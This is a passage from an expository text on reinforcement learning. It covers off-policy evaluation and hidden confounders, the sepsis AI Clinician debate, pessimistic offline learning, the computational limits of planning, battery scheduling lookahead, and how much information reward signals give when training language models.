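- **Actions have no random effects.** In that case, Foster and colleagues note, a small C and a set that includes the true values are enough.

A designer can rarely verify these conditions from the records alone. The theorems concern the worst case, so ordinary problems may be easier, but related difficulties appear in practice. Chaudhry and Ren describe an experiment with a simulated walking robot in *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers used features from a trained neural network to evaluate a policy from a million samples of its own behaviour. Adding records of random behaviour made the evaluation much less accurate, even though all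 the original records were kept.

### Judging a new policy from old records

The most direct way to evaluate a policy is to find records in which people happened to do what it recommends. Suppose each record contains 20 decisions, and each decision independently has an 80% chance of matching a new deterministic policy. The chance that all 20 match is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.15%, which leaves about 115 usable records out of 10,000.

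If 80% of patients in those 115 records survived, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so a hospital could easily miss an improvement of 5 points or see one that isn't there. With 10,000 matching records, the margin would be 0.8 points.

*Importance sampling* is the general form of this method. It multiplies each record's return by the probability of its actions under the new policy, divided by their probability under the old one. In the example, a complete match gets a weight of 1/0.8²⁰, or about 87, and every other record gets zero. The average of the weighted returns is correct over many repetitions, but the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Jiang and Xie call this the *curse of horizon*. Companies do use the method for single decisions, where this problem does not arise.

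Value estimates can use records that only partly match the policy being evaluated. If two patients reach the same state by different treatments, both records help estimate what happens next. But the estimates need Bellman completeness or a similar assumption, and the state must include everything relevant.

Neither method can correct for a cause missing from the records. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains that off-policy estimates measure the causal effects of a new policy only if further conditions hold. One is *sequential exchangeability*, which requires that, among cases with the same recorded history, the choice of action does not depend on anything else that affects the outcome.

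Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but their doctors can see that half are severely ill. A drug raises survival from 40% to 50% for severe cases and from 90% to 95% for mild ones. Doctors give it to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. In the records, 59% of treated patients survive, compared with 80% of untreated patients, so the drug appears to lower survival even though it raises it in both groups. Importance sampling gives the same wrong result, because it weights patients by their chance of receiving the treatment they got, and the records put that chance at 50% for everyone. More records of the same kind would reduce the random error in the estimate but not this bias.

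### The sepsis case

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but the best doses are uncertain. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They grouped patients' conditions into 750 states and learned a policy that chose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. They trained the policy on records of about 17,000 admissions to intensive care and tested it on a separate American database of about 79,000 admissions.

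The researchers estimated that the policy's treatments were reliably better, on average, than the doctors'. In the test records, mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations.

Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, objected to this kind of evidence in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). They warned that researchers' summaries of a patient's history can omit factors that affect both treatment and death, and that importance sampling estimates can depend on very few patients. Three days of decisions at four-hour intervals make 18 steps, so the earlier calculation applies almost unchanged.

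The finding about matching doses is weak evidence for a similar reason. Severely ill patients tend to receive more drugs and are more likely to die. A policy that recommends low doses will therefore agree with doctors mostly about milder cases, and those patients would have done better than severely ill ones under almost any treatment.

Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, examined the policy's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether they made clinical sense. This check is useful because a good average can hide dangerous recommendations in rare states. Komorowski and colleagues replied in 2019 with a fuller account of their method. In 2022, members of the group tested the policy on four hazardous situations defined with clinicians. They reported that it made fewer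 hazardous choices than doctors in three of them, and that a revised reward improved its safety further. This answers part of the objection, but the evidence still came from old records, so it could not establish whether patients would live longer under the policy.

Later studies have addressed narrower questions. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025) learned a rule only for when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving another drug. In separate records from 227 American hospitals, the odds of death were about 19% lower when doctors had acted as the rule recommended, after adjustment for measured differences between patients. Far more records match a rule for the single decision to start a drug than a rule that chooses repeatedly among 25 doses. But the result could still be misleading if the records omit whatever made doctors start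 the drug early, and only a randomised trial would remove that doubt.

The general situation has changed little since then. Jiang and Xie still list adaptive clinical trials among the applications researchers hope for. Rawat concludes in 2026 that the successes of reinforcement learning remain limited by its reliance on accurate simulators, which do not exist for patients with sepsis.

### Pessimism about the unfamiliar

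A learner with fixed records can lower its ratings of options that rarely appear in them, just as a planner can lower its rating of a shortcut when its environment models disagree about it. The learner ranks each option by the low end of its estimated range. Suppose the usual route is estimated at 6 ± 0.5 points from 400 trips, and a shortcut at 9 ± 5 points from four trips. The learner ranks the usual route higher because the low end of its range is 5.5, while the shortcut's is 4.

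This rule limits the robot's loss if every true value lies within its range. The chosen route is then worth at least the lower end of its range, which is at least as high as the lower end for the best route. So the robot loses at most the gap between the best route's true value and its lower end. If the usual route is best and worth 6, the robot loses at most 0.5 points, no matter how uncertain the shortcut's value is.

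In problems with many steps, a pessimistic learner can keep every value function that fits the records reasonably well, score each policy by the least favourable of these functions, and choose the policy with the highest score. Jiang and Xie show that the chosen policy is nearly as good as any policy that the records cover well, even if the records cover other policies badly. The learner must still be able to represent the true values.

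One practical method, conservative Q-learning (Kumar et al., 2020), approximates this by adding a training penalty that lowers the value estimates for actions the learner favours, relative to those for recorded actions. Fujimoto and colleagues instead restrict which actions the learner can choose. A generative network proposes actions like those in the records, a second network may adjust them slightly, and the learner picks the one with the highest estimated value. They prove that, in a finite problem without randomness, a simple version of this method does at least as well as the recorded policy from any state in the records.

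Implicit Q-learning avoids evaluating unrecorded actions. Its central idea, which *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) also uses, is to estimate a state's value as an *expectile* of the values of recorded actions. An expectile is like an average that gives more weight to errors on one side. If two equally common actions are worth 0 and 10, the average is 5 and the 0.7 expectile is 7. This moves the estimate closer to the better action's value without taking a maximum over untried actions. In the endless aisle, where slow is the only recorded action, the estimate is 10, which is correct.

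As with the penalty for disagreement, the designer has to judge how strong the pessimism should be. If it is too weak, extrapolation error returns, and there may be no reliable way to find the right strength without new trials. A pessimistic learner also can't detect hidden causes. In the drug example, thousands of records would give narrow ranges around the wrong survival rates, and the learner would confidently withhold the drug.

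### Long horizons

More data alone may not make offline learning work on long tasks. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park et al., 2025) tested several methods on datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual. Many of the methods levelled off well below the best possible performance, and the experiments suggested that the long horizon was the main cause. Each Bellman update relies on a value estimate from one step later, so errors can accumulate over many updates before information about a distant reward reaches the start of the task.

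Methods that shortened the horizon did substantially better. One way to shorten it is to add up the recorded rewards over several steps before using an estimate of the rest. If a task takes 1,000 steps and each update spans 50, a chain of 20 updates connects a reward at the end to the start. Another way is to split the policy in two. One part chooses intermediate goals and the other reaches them, so each solves a shorter problem.

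The sum of the recorded rewards depends on what the old policy did during those 50 steps. If that policy drove badly after a good turn, the turn will look bad. Longer spans reduce the accumulation of errors but make it harder to improve on the old policy.

Another option is to plan with an environment model learned from the records. Younger tested a planner that improves a sampled plan step by step under a safety constraint, in two simulated navigation tasks. When it looked 20 or 30 steps ahead, it earned significantly more reward than planners that only sample plans, given equal computing time. In the main comparison it also broke the safety rules less often, but that difference was not statistically significant. The constraint applies only to predicted states, so the planner could still exploit errors in the model.

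## Too little computation to plan ahead

Suppose the warehouse has a reward that matches the true objective and an environment model with no errors. Then e is zero in the earlier loss bound, 2e + o, and any remaining loss comes from o, the gap between the plan the search finds and the best plan. This gap can still be large, because the number of possible plans quickly exceeds what any computer can examine.

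If one computer controls ten robots and each robot makes one of five possible moves every second, the computer chooses among 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, joint actions each time. Looking ten seconds ahead by brute force means comparing 5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹, sequences. A trillion computers that each checked a trillion sequences a second would need more than 10³⁸ years to check them all.

Many of these sequences lead to the same arrangement of robots, so a planner can save work by solving the Bellman equation once for each state. But ten robots on a floor of 1,000 squares have about 10³⁰ possible arrangements. One pass over them at a billion states a second would take about 30 trillion years, and adding an eleventh robot would make it nearly a thousand times longer. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this growth the *curse of dimensionality*.

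### What complexity theory rules out

A better algorithm might avoid some of this work, but complexity theory limits how much. When the planner can observe the whole state, standard methods find the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that this problem is *P-complete*, so highly parallel computers probably cannot solve it much faster. The exception is a deterministic environment, where parallel methods work very well.

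An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states is still too slow when there are 10³⁰ states. A page of rules can describe the ten robots, but the table of states those rules imply would not fit on any computer. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that when the description is very compact, no algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description.

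Hidden information makes planning harder still. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that partially observed problems with a fixed number of steps are *PSPACE-complete*. This means they are as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Every known method can take exponentially long, because a plan needs a separate branch for everything the robot might observe. A robot with no sensors and five moves has 9,765,625 possible ten-step plans. If a sensor gives one of two readings after each move, a plan must specify 1,023 choices, and there are about 10⁷¹⁵ plans.

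Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that even unlimited computation beforehand would probably not give the robot a quick way to look up the best action. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that it is also very hard to find the best policy that fits in a small program, which a designer might settle for instead. Even calculating one small policy's expected return exactly is hard, though running the policy many times in the environment model gives a good estimate.

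If the ten robots can't share what they observe, planning becomes even harder, and no polynomial-time method can solve every case. Sending all the observations to one central computer avoids that extra difficulty.

Some planning problems have no general method of solution when the number of steps is unlimited. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* that no program, however long it runs, can correctly determine in every case whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. The same holds for whether some policy's return exceeds a threshold, with or without discounting.

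The 1999 abstract extends these results to approximate answers, but *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), by the same researchers, limits that claim to problems without discounting. With discounting, distant rewards count for so little that a planner can ignore them. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, all rewards after step 688 together add less than 0.1 to the return. A planner can therefore approximate the best return to any desired accuracy, given enough time. The exact question remains undecidable because the best return might equal the threshold, and no finite approximation can confirm that they are equal.

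Without discounting, no program can reliably distinguish a robot whose best chance of reaching its goal is above two thirds from one whose best chance is below one third. In *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found a large class of problems in which a program can approximate this chance to any precision. In these problems, a robot that knows the current state can always work out the next one from its action and what it then observes. This condition holds if the robot doesn't know which of three lifts is broken today, because the broken lift stays the same while the robot investigates. It doesn't hold if forklifts turn at random behind the racks, because the robot can lose track of where they are. The calculation is guaranteed to finish, but it may not finish before the robot has to act.

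A designer can make an impossible planning problem solvable, though still slow to solve, by setting a deadline or a discount factor. But a discount factor that is too low makes the agent ignore later consequences that matter, as in the flat battery example.

### Sampling the future

A planner that only has to choose the next action can ignore most of the state space. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) gives a method whose running time does not depend on the number of states. The method needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state.

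From the current state, the planner simulates each of k actions C times. It repeats this from every resulting state, to a depth of H steps. It then works backwards from the deepest states, valuing each action at its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the C sampled next states. Each state gets the value of its best action. The robot then takes the best first action, observes what happens and plans again.

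The C samples may miss most of the possible next states, but the planner only has to estimate the average value of those states. A poll of a thousand voters works for the same reason, and it is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

The tree has about (kC)ᴴ branches. With five actions and ten samples of each, that is 125,000 branches at a depth of three, 312 million at five and about 10¹⁷ at ten. Guaranteeing a good result requires a much larger tree. For five actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and a permitted loss of 1 point, the formula in the theorem requires a depth of 79 and about 57 billion samples per action, which makes about 10⁹⁰⁵ branches. Kearns and colleagues suggest taking fewer samples at deeper levels, where errors matter less, which reduces the running time to roughly its square root but still leaves more than 10⁴⁵⁰ branches. Practical versions therefore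 use far smaller trees, without the guarantee.

Any planner that has only a simulator will, in some cases, need a number of queries that grows exponentially with how far ahead it plans. The proof uses a tree in which each state offers two actions and only one randomly chosen end point has a reward. With 20 levels there are 1,048,576 end points, and each query to the simulator can rule out a few of them at best. Even with a perfect simulator, the planner needs some hint about where to look if it is to avoid searching a large share of the tree.

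Planning can be much easier when different sequences of moves lead to the same state. If one robot moves deterministically on a floor of 1,000 squares, there are about 95 trillion sequences of 20 moves. But the robot can be on at most 1,000 squares at each step, so a planner that merges identical states has to consider at most 20,000 combinations of square and step.

### AIXI and unlimited computation

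AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical definition of a planner with no limit on computation. It doesn't need a correct environment model because it considers every computable environment. Each environment is a program that predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive. AIXI keeps the programs that reproduce everything observed so far and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs count for more. It then considers every possible future up to the end of its lifetime and takes the action with the highest weighted reward.

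For example, suppose only two programs fit the past, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight. It predicts 1 point for turning left and 0 for turning right, while the longer one predicts 0 for left and 10 for right. The expected reward is then 8/9 of a point for left and 10/9 for right, so AIXI turns right.

No computer can carry out this calculation in general, because some programs run forever without producing their next prediction and no procedure can identify all of them. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. A computer could run this version in principle, but even at a length of 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, there are about 10³⁰ programs to consider. A version restricted to a narrow class of environments has had some success with simple games, including a partially observable form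 of Pac-Man.

AIXI is useful mainly as a reference point, since it separates defining good behaviour from computing it.

### How a search that stops too soon behaves

Real planners stop searching early, which leads to some recognisable mistakes. Suppose the robot looks ten steps ahead and can deliver either a nearby parcel for 1 point in ten steps or a distant one for 10 points in twelve. The reward for the distant parcel lies beyond the lookahead, so that plan appears to earn nothing, and the robot chooses the nearby parcel. If another nearby parcel is always waiting, the robot never makes the better trip, and in 120 steps it earns 12 points instead of 100.

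Extending the robot's lookahead from ten steps to twelve would change its choice even though the reward stayed the same. This would show that the short lookahead caused the original choice, which an observer might otherwise blame on the designers setting the reward for distant parcels too low.

A planner with a short lookahead may also accept a small loss to push a larger, unavoidable one beyond the steps it considers, which chess programmers call the *horizon effect*. Suppose the robot has damaged a parcel and must take it to the returns desk, where it will lose 5 points. A detour would lose 1 point and delay this by ten steps. In a ten-step plan, the detour appears to reduce the loss from 5 points to 1, because the larger loss now falls on step eleven. Ten steps later, the planner makes the same mistake again. After five detours the robot has lost 5 points and still has to visit the desk.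 Discounting doesn't justify the detour, since at γ = 0.99 postponing the 5-point loss by ten steps gains only about half a point, less than the 1 point the detour loses. In chess, the effect can look like a series of pointless sacrifices, each of which delays the loss of a more valuable piece.

Monte Carlo tree search can look much further ahead along promising lines, but it may miss a narrow trap. The averaging that probably helped AlphaZero can also hide a single disastrous reply. Suppose a move in a board game loses by force, but only if the opponent finds the one right reply out of 30 on each of the next three turns. If a simulation picks replies at random, it has a 1 in 27,000 chance of picking all three. With 800 simulations, the search has about a 3% chance of reaching the loss at least once, and one loss among 800 results would hardly change the average.

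An exhaustive search of the next five moves would examine about 24 million positions, which Stockfish could do in less than a second at the speed it reached against AlphaZero. Monte Carlo search eventually finds such a trap too, because it gives more simulations to replies that turn out well for the opponent. But it first needs enough simulations to identify the right reply, and a neural network that rates that reply as unlikely delays this further.

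### When a deeper search chooses worse

Looking further ahead can make a planner's choice worse, even when every prediction is exact. Suppose a trip upstairs earns 2 points at step three for dropping off a parcel, loses 5 at step six because of a long wait for the lift, and earns 10 at step nine for a second delivery. Staying downstairs earns nothing. With three steps of lookahead, the trip totals 2 points, so the planner goes. With six steps the total is −3, so it stays. With nine it is 7, so it goes. Three steps gave the right choice only by luck, and six gave the wrong one because they included the wait for the lift but not the second delivery.

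When the value estimates at the end of a search are noisy, a deeper search can choose worse than a shallow one. In the earlier example of the optimiser's curse, a planner abandoned the better, familiar route 16% of the time when it had one worthless shortcut to consider and 82% of the time when it had ten. If there is instead a single shortcut that splits into ten branches, a search that stops before the split uses one estimate and makes this mistake 16% of the time, while a search one step deeper uses the highest of ten estimates and makes it 82% of the time.

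This happens only when the estimates are no more accurate at the deeper level, their errors are largely independent, and the bad option has more branches or noisier ones. If a network overrates all ten branches by the same amount, picking the highest adds no further error. If both options split into ten equally noisy branches, both look better by about the same amount.

In a game, looking one move deeper can make a program much worse at recognising a won position. A position is won only if it stays won after every reply. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies to a won position, and the program judges each resulting position correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. It will judge all 30 correctly only 4% of the time. Real chess programs usually benefit from deeper search, probably because they make the same errors on similar positions and because many lines end in checkmate or another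 definite result that needs no estimate.

### Approximations and what they cost

The usual way to extend a short search is to add an estimate of the return after the cut-off. If this estimate is wrong by at most E points, discounting reduces the error's effect on the first decision to at most γᴴE in a search of H steps. At γ = 0.99, that limit is 90% of E for a ten-step search and 37% for a hundred-step search. When the effective horizon is long and the search is short, the robot's choices therefore depend mostly on the estimate. Someone has to write the estimate by hand or train a network to produce it, and training also takes computation.

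Pruning saves time by skipping plans that can't beat the best one found so far. Suppose the robot can earn at most 1 point a step and the planner has already found a plan worth 8. If another plan has earned 2 points with five steps left, it can reach 7 at most, so the planner can discard it. This kind of pruning never loses the best plan, but it helps only if the assumed maximum for future reward is close to what the robot can really earn. Many programs also discard moves that merely look unpromising. They can then look much further ahead, but they may miss a good plan that starts badly, such as backing away from the goal to let another robot pass.

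A planner can also divide the problem by planning for one robot at a time and treating the earlier robots' plans as fixed. Over ten steps, it then has to check about 98 million sequences for all ten robots instead of 8 × 10⁶⁹. But the first robot may take the only route through a narrow aisle and trap the second, when a joint plan would have had the first robot wait.

Hierarchical planning divides a task into consecutive stages and plans each one separately. A 20-step journey has 95 trillion possible sequences of five moves, while four separately planned stages of five steps have 12,500 in total. However, the robot must pass through the chosen intermediate points even if the best route avoids them. The fastest way to finish one stage may also leave the robot badly placed for the next, for example facing the wrong way in an aisle where it can't turn.

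Most planners combine these methods with replanning. When the environment model is exact, the benefit is that each new search looks one step further into the future. But the robot has to repeat the search before every action, and it may do something irreversible before the search looks far enough ahead to predict the consequences. Replanning also let the robot with the damaged parcel keep putting off going to the returns desk.

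Some methods for partially observed problems also calculate how much return they may be losing. Heuristic search value iteration keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best return. Fijalkow and colleagues note that, with discounting, the gap between the bounds eventually becomes as small as the user wants. A designer who runs out of time can use the gap to see how large the remaining loss might be. PRISM and Storm, two programs for checking the reliability of systems, calculate similar bounds without discounting, but those bounds may never meet.

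### How far ahead a battery should plan

Researchers can use energy storage to measure how much profit a short lookahead loses. The owner of a storage system buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. In *How long is long enough?*, Prat, Lusby and colleagues (2024) calculated schedules for four systems over three months of Danish electricity prices from 2024. They assumed that the owner knew the prices within the lookahead, so errors in the environment model did not affect the results. The owner followed each schedule for one day before replanning.

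The fast systems held 10 kilowatt-hours and took 12 hours to charge, while the slow ones held 50 and took 56 hours. The leaking system lost 1% of its energy every hour. The table shows profit in euros. In the first column of results, the owner planned one day at a time and had to end each day with the storage half full. In the last column, the lookahead was long enough to guarantee the best decisions.

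| Storage system | Half full every night | Two days ahead | Five days ahead | Long enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 35.11 | 40.82 | 40.85 | 40.85 |
| Fast, inefficient | 10.58 | 16.99 | 18.01 | 18.04 |
| Slow | 37.80 | 53.36 | 59.08 | 59.23 |
| Slow, leaking | −10.86 | 20.79 | 40.69 | 40.76 |

Looking only two days ahead barely reduced the profit from the fast, efficient system but halved the profit from the slow, leaking one. Requiring the leaking system to return to half full every night turned its profit into a loss, because a half-full system loses about 6 kilowatt-hours a day that the owner has to replace, whereas the best schedule keeps it nearly empty. The rule about the final level is a crude value estimate at the cut-off, and here it did more harm than the short lookahead.

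Prat and colleagues also give an exact test of whether a lookahead is long enough. The owner solves the scheduling problem twice, once with the storage ending as empty as possible and once with it ending as full as possible. If both schedules leave the same amount of energy at the end of the first day, prices after the lookahead cannot change the first day's decisions. Whatever those prices are, the best final level lies between the two extremes, and the best schedule for that level stays between the two calculated schedules.

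Sometimes no lookahead, however long, passes the test. Suppose the storage is half full, today's price is 100 and every later price is 90. Charging and discharging lose energy, so the owner must buy 1.23 units of electricity for every unit sold later. Selling a unit today would earn 100, but replacing it later would cost 111. The owner should therefore keep the electricity if the storage must end up full, but sell today at the higher price if it must end up empty, however distant the end is.

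The lookahead that the test requires also varies widely. It reached 410 hours in the Danish data, and for one day it ranged from 36 to 91 hours depending only on how the researchers ordered the same later prices. But a system can fail the test and still lose little. The fast, efficient system often needed a lookahead of more than two days to pass, yet planning two days ahead cost it only 0.1% of its profit. In another case, a 90-hour lookahead failed the test and the worst-case formula allowed a loss of 64.74 euros, but the actual loss was zero.

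A designer who can accept a small loss may therefore prefer to extend the lookahead until the profit stops rising. de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling across Data Uncertainty, Battery Design, and Planning Horizons*, using artificial prices based on the Estonian market. With nearly perfect forecasts, the most profitable lookahead was 9 hours for a battery that charges in one hour, and 26 to 29 hours for systems that take four hours or more. Larger forecast errors generally shortened the most profitable lookahead, as expected with a faulty environment model. In some of the cases with longer lookaheads, the profit had almost levelled off well before its peak, so a shorter lookahead would have earned nearly as much.

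## Too little training to learn a good policy

A planner computes before every action. Training does most of that computation in advance, so a finished policy can choose an action almost at once. If training ends too early, the policy performs worse than the best one even when the reward and the simulator are exact. This shortfall is again part of o in the earlier loss bound, 2e + o.

### How many samples a table needs

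Suppose a learner keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action, and has a simulator that it can start in any state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. With S states and A actions, the number of simulated steps it needs to find a policy within ε of the best return is about

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²),

ignoring constants and logarithms. This is the *minimax* rate, meaning that no method can guarantee a better one on the hardest problems of that size. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two methods achieve it for any ε up to the largest possible return. Both methods estimate the transition probabilities from samples and then plan with the estimates.

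For 100 states, 5 actions and an error of 1, the formula gives 500,000 samples at γ = 0.9 and 500 million, a thousand times as many, at γ = 0.99. Part of the increase comes from a stricter target. Returns can reach 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so an error of 1 is 10% of the range at 0.9 but 1% at 0.99. If the allowed error is 10% of the range in both cases, γ = 0.99 requires 5 million samples, ten times as many as γ = 0.9.

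The horizon is cubed because errors accumulate over steps. If the effective horizon is h, the variance of the return is at most h², or about h per step. Averaging N samples of each state-action pair leaves an error of about √(h/N) per step. In the worst case, h such errors all have the same sign and add up to √(h³/N), so keeping the total below ε takes about h³/ε² samples per pair.

A loose guarantee can greatly overstate how many samples learning needs. A 1999 bound for a form of Q-learning, included in Li, Wei and colleagues' comparison, grows with the seventh power of the horizon instead of the cube. For the same problem at γ = 0.99, it gives 5 × 10¹⁶ samples.

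*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) points out that the learner can find a good policy without an accurate environment model. With a million states, γ = 0.9 and an error of 1, the formula gives 1,000 samples per state-action pair. That is too few to estimate a million transition probabilities accurately, but the learner only needs the average value of the next state, as in sparse sampling.

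A real robot can't start in an arbitrary state. Chaudhry and Ren report a 1998 proof by Kearns and Singh that the number of samples needed can still be polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. Kearns and Singh's learner uses what it has already learned to plan routes to states it has too little data about.

### Why networks need less data but lose the guarantee

The minimax rate grows in proportion to the number of states, so it is of no use for ten robots with 10³⁰ arrangements. *Function approximation* replaces the table with a formula or neural network that has far fewer parameters than there are states. One experience changes the estimates for many similar states, so a robot that skids on one wet square can learn to brake earlier on every wet square. AlphaZero learned chess from a tiny fraction of the possible positions.

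The guarantee assumes that each entry in the table can take any value and depends only on its own samples. A network may be unable to represent the true values, and correcting its estimate for one state can make its estimate for another less accurate.

Chaudhry and Ren trace the difficulty to limits on reusing data. In ordinary prediction, every example tests every candidate formula, so about 1,400 examples are enough to choose among a million formulas to within 0.1, again ignoring constants. A record of a robot's actions, however, tests only the policies that would have taken the same actions. With random choices among five actions over ten steps, this curse of horizon multiplies the number of records needed by about 10 million.

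Without further assumptions, no method can avoid this exponential growth, and some natural assumptions don't prevent it. Chaudhry and Ren describe proofs that a learner may need exponentially many steps even when a weighted sum of known features gives the best policy's values exactly. These proofs apply to a learner that collects its own data, unlike the earlier limits on offline learning, which came from fixed records. The success of neural networks therefore suggests that many practical problems have some helpful structure, but a designer can rarely confirm this before training.

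### What a pass or a fail can teach

Even a learner that generalises well may receive very little information. A *bit* is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If a rollout passes a test with probability p, its result carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%. At 1%, each success carries 6.6 bits, but 99 rollouts in 100 are failures that carry about 0.014 bits each. The formula is symmetrical, so a policy that already succeeds 99% of the time also learns at most 0.08 bits per rollout about how to become more reliable.

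The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that this makes reinforcement learning of language models extremely inefficient. *Pretraining* teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. Ord estimates that each token offers at most 16 bits of information early in pretraining and about 3 bits later. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most 1 bit after a whole rollout, which may be 10,000 tokens of reasoning or, for a long software task, a million. On these figures, pretraining offers between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token.

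An essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website adds that each answer also provides little information for most of training. Suppose a language model gives the right next word a probability of 1 in 100,000. If it sees the right word, it gains 16.6 bits of information. If it guesses and finds out only whether the guess was right, it gains about 0.0002 bits on average. The essay assumes that every tenfold improvement in the success rate takes a similar amount of computation. If so, most of the computation is done while guesses provide almost no information.

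The essay also claims that rewards become more informative than correct answers once the success rate passes 50%, but a reader's comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site shows this is wrong. If three words have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, seeing the right one gives 1.49 bits on average, while finding out whether the first guess was right gives only 1 bit.

### Why so few bits can be enough

Language models still improve quickly under reinforcement learning. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as speculative, notes that large gains can appear within ten updates. It suggests that the few bits reinforcement learning provides all concern success at the task, while most of the bits in pretraining concern details that don't affect it. As evidence, it reports that training a language model to copy its own successful answers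 works less well than reinforcement learning, even though copying provides a signal at every token. Ord also concedes that some information is worth more than other information, and that his figures are only an upper limit on how much a language model learns.

Experiments with very small updates support this reply. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* describes training on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers to each, which supplies at most 320,000 bits of information. The researchers froze the language model and trained only a small added component with 3 million parameters. This worked as well as training the whole network, as they had expected from the amount of information.

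In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers (208 bits) in a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Its score on school mathematics rose from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning, but only to 83% when it learned to copy worked solutions. With 120 numbers, it scored 95% with reinforcement learning and 84% with copying.

The language model probably learned less mathematics than the gain of 15 points suggests. In a second set of results, with a baseline taken from earlier work, the same untrained model scores 88% on the same test, so part of the gain may have come from presenting answers in the expected form. Morris and colleagues also mention that this family of language models may have been pretrained on similar problems. But across six benchmarks, training 196 numbers gave 87% of the improvement from training the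 whole network, so the effect wasn't limited to one easy test.

Both sides can be right, because reinforcement learning can be an efficient way to adjust a capable language model even though it is a hopeless way to teach a model language. Selecting one of a million habits that a model already has takes 20 bits. In principle, 20 rollouts could supply them at a success rate of 50%, or about 250 rollouts at 1%. Pretraining on 10 trillion tokens, at Ord's 3 bits per token, supplies 30 trillion bits. Supplying that many through rollouts of 10,000 tokens would take at least 3 × 10¹⁷ tokens.

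Similarly, according to the blog post, the early Atari programs needed very long training partly because they had to learn everything from the reward, including how to see. Ord's own explanation is that pretraining teaches a wide range of skills, while reinforcement learning improves only the few that developers choose to train.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's published benchmark results that a developer has to increase training computation 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in computation per answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on scaling are thin, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Low information per token would explain diminishing returns only if the rate fell during training, as it does when rollouts get longer. A constant low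 rate would make all progress take more computation, without making returns diminish.

### A training curve with a ceiling

Better data on scaling come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) training language models, mostly on mathematics. They measured success on 1,000 problems held out from the training set and found that it followed an S-shaped curve. After C hours of computation,

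success = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint/C)ᴮ).

The midpoint is the amount of computation needed to achieve half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose the success rate starts at 0.21 and has a ceiling of 0.61, with a midpoint of 2,000 hours and B = 1. The success rate is then 0.41 after 2,000 hours, 0.53 after 8,000, 0.57 after 16,000 and 0.60 after 100,000.

A short test can therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong method. Suppose a second method has a ceiling of only 0.52 but a midpoint of 1,000 hours. After 1,000 hours it is ahead of the first method, 0.37 to 0.34, but after 16,000 hours it is behind, 0.50 to 0.57.

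Several choices raised the ceiling when Khatri and colleagues tested them separately. The largest reported gain, from 0.52 to 0.61, came from calculating the network's final layer at higher numerical precision. Changing the training objective, using larger batches and training a larger language model also raised the ceiling. So did allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, although this slowed progress at first. Other choices, including how the software scaled the rewards and whether it kept generating answers while the network was updating, mainly affected speed.

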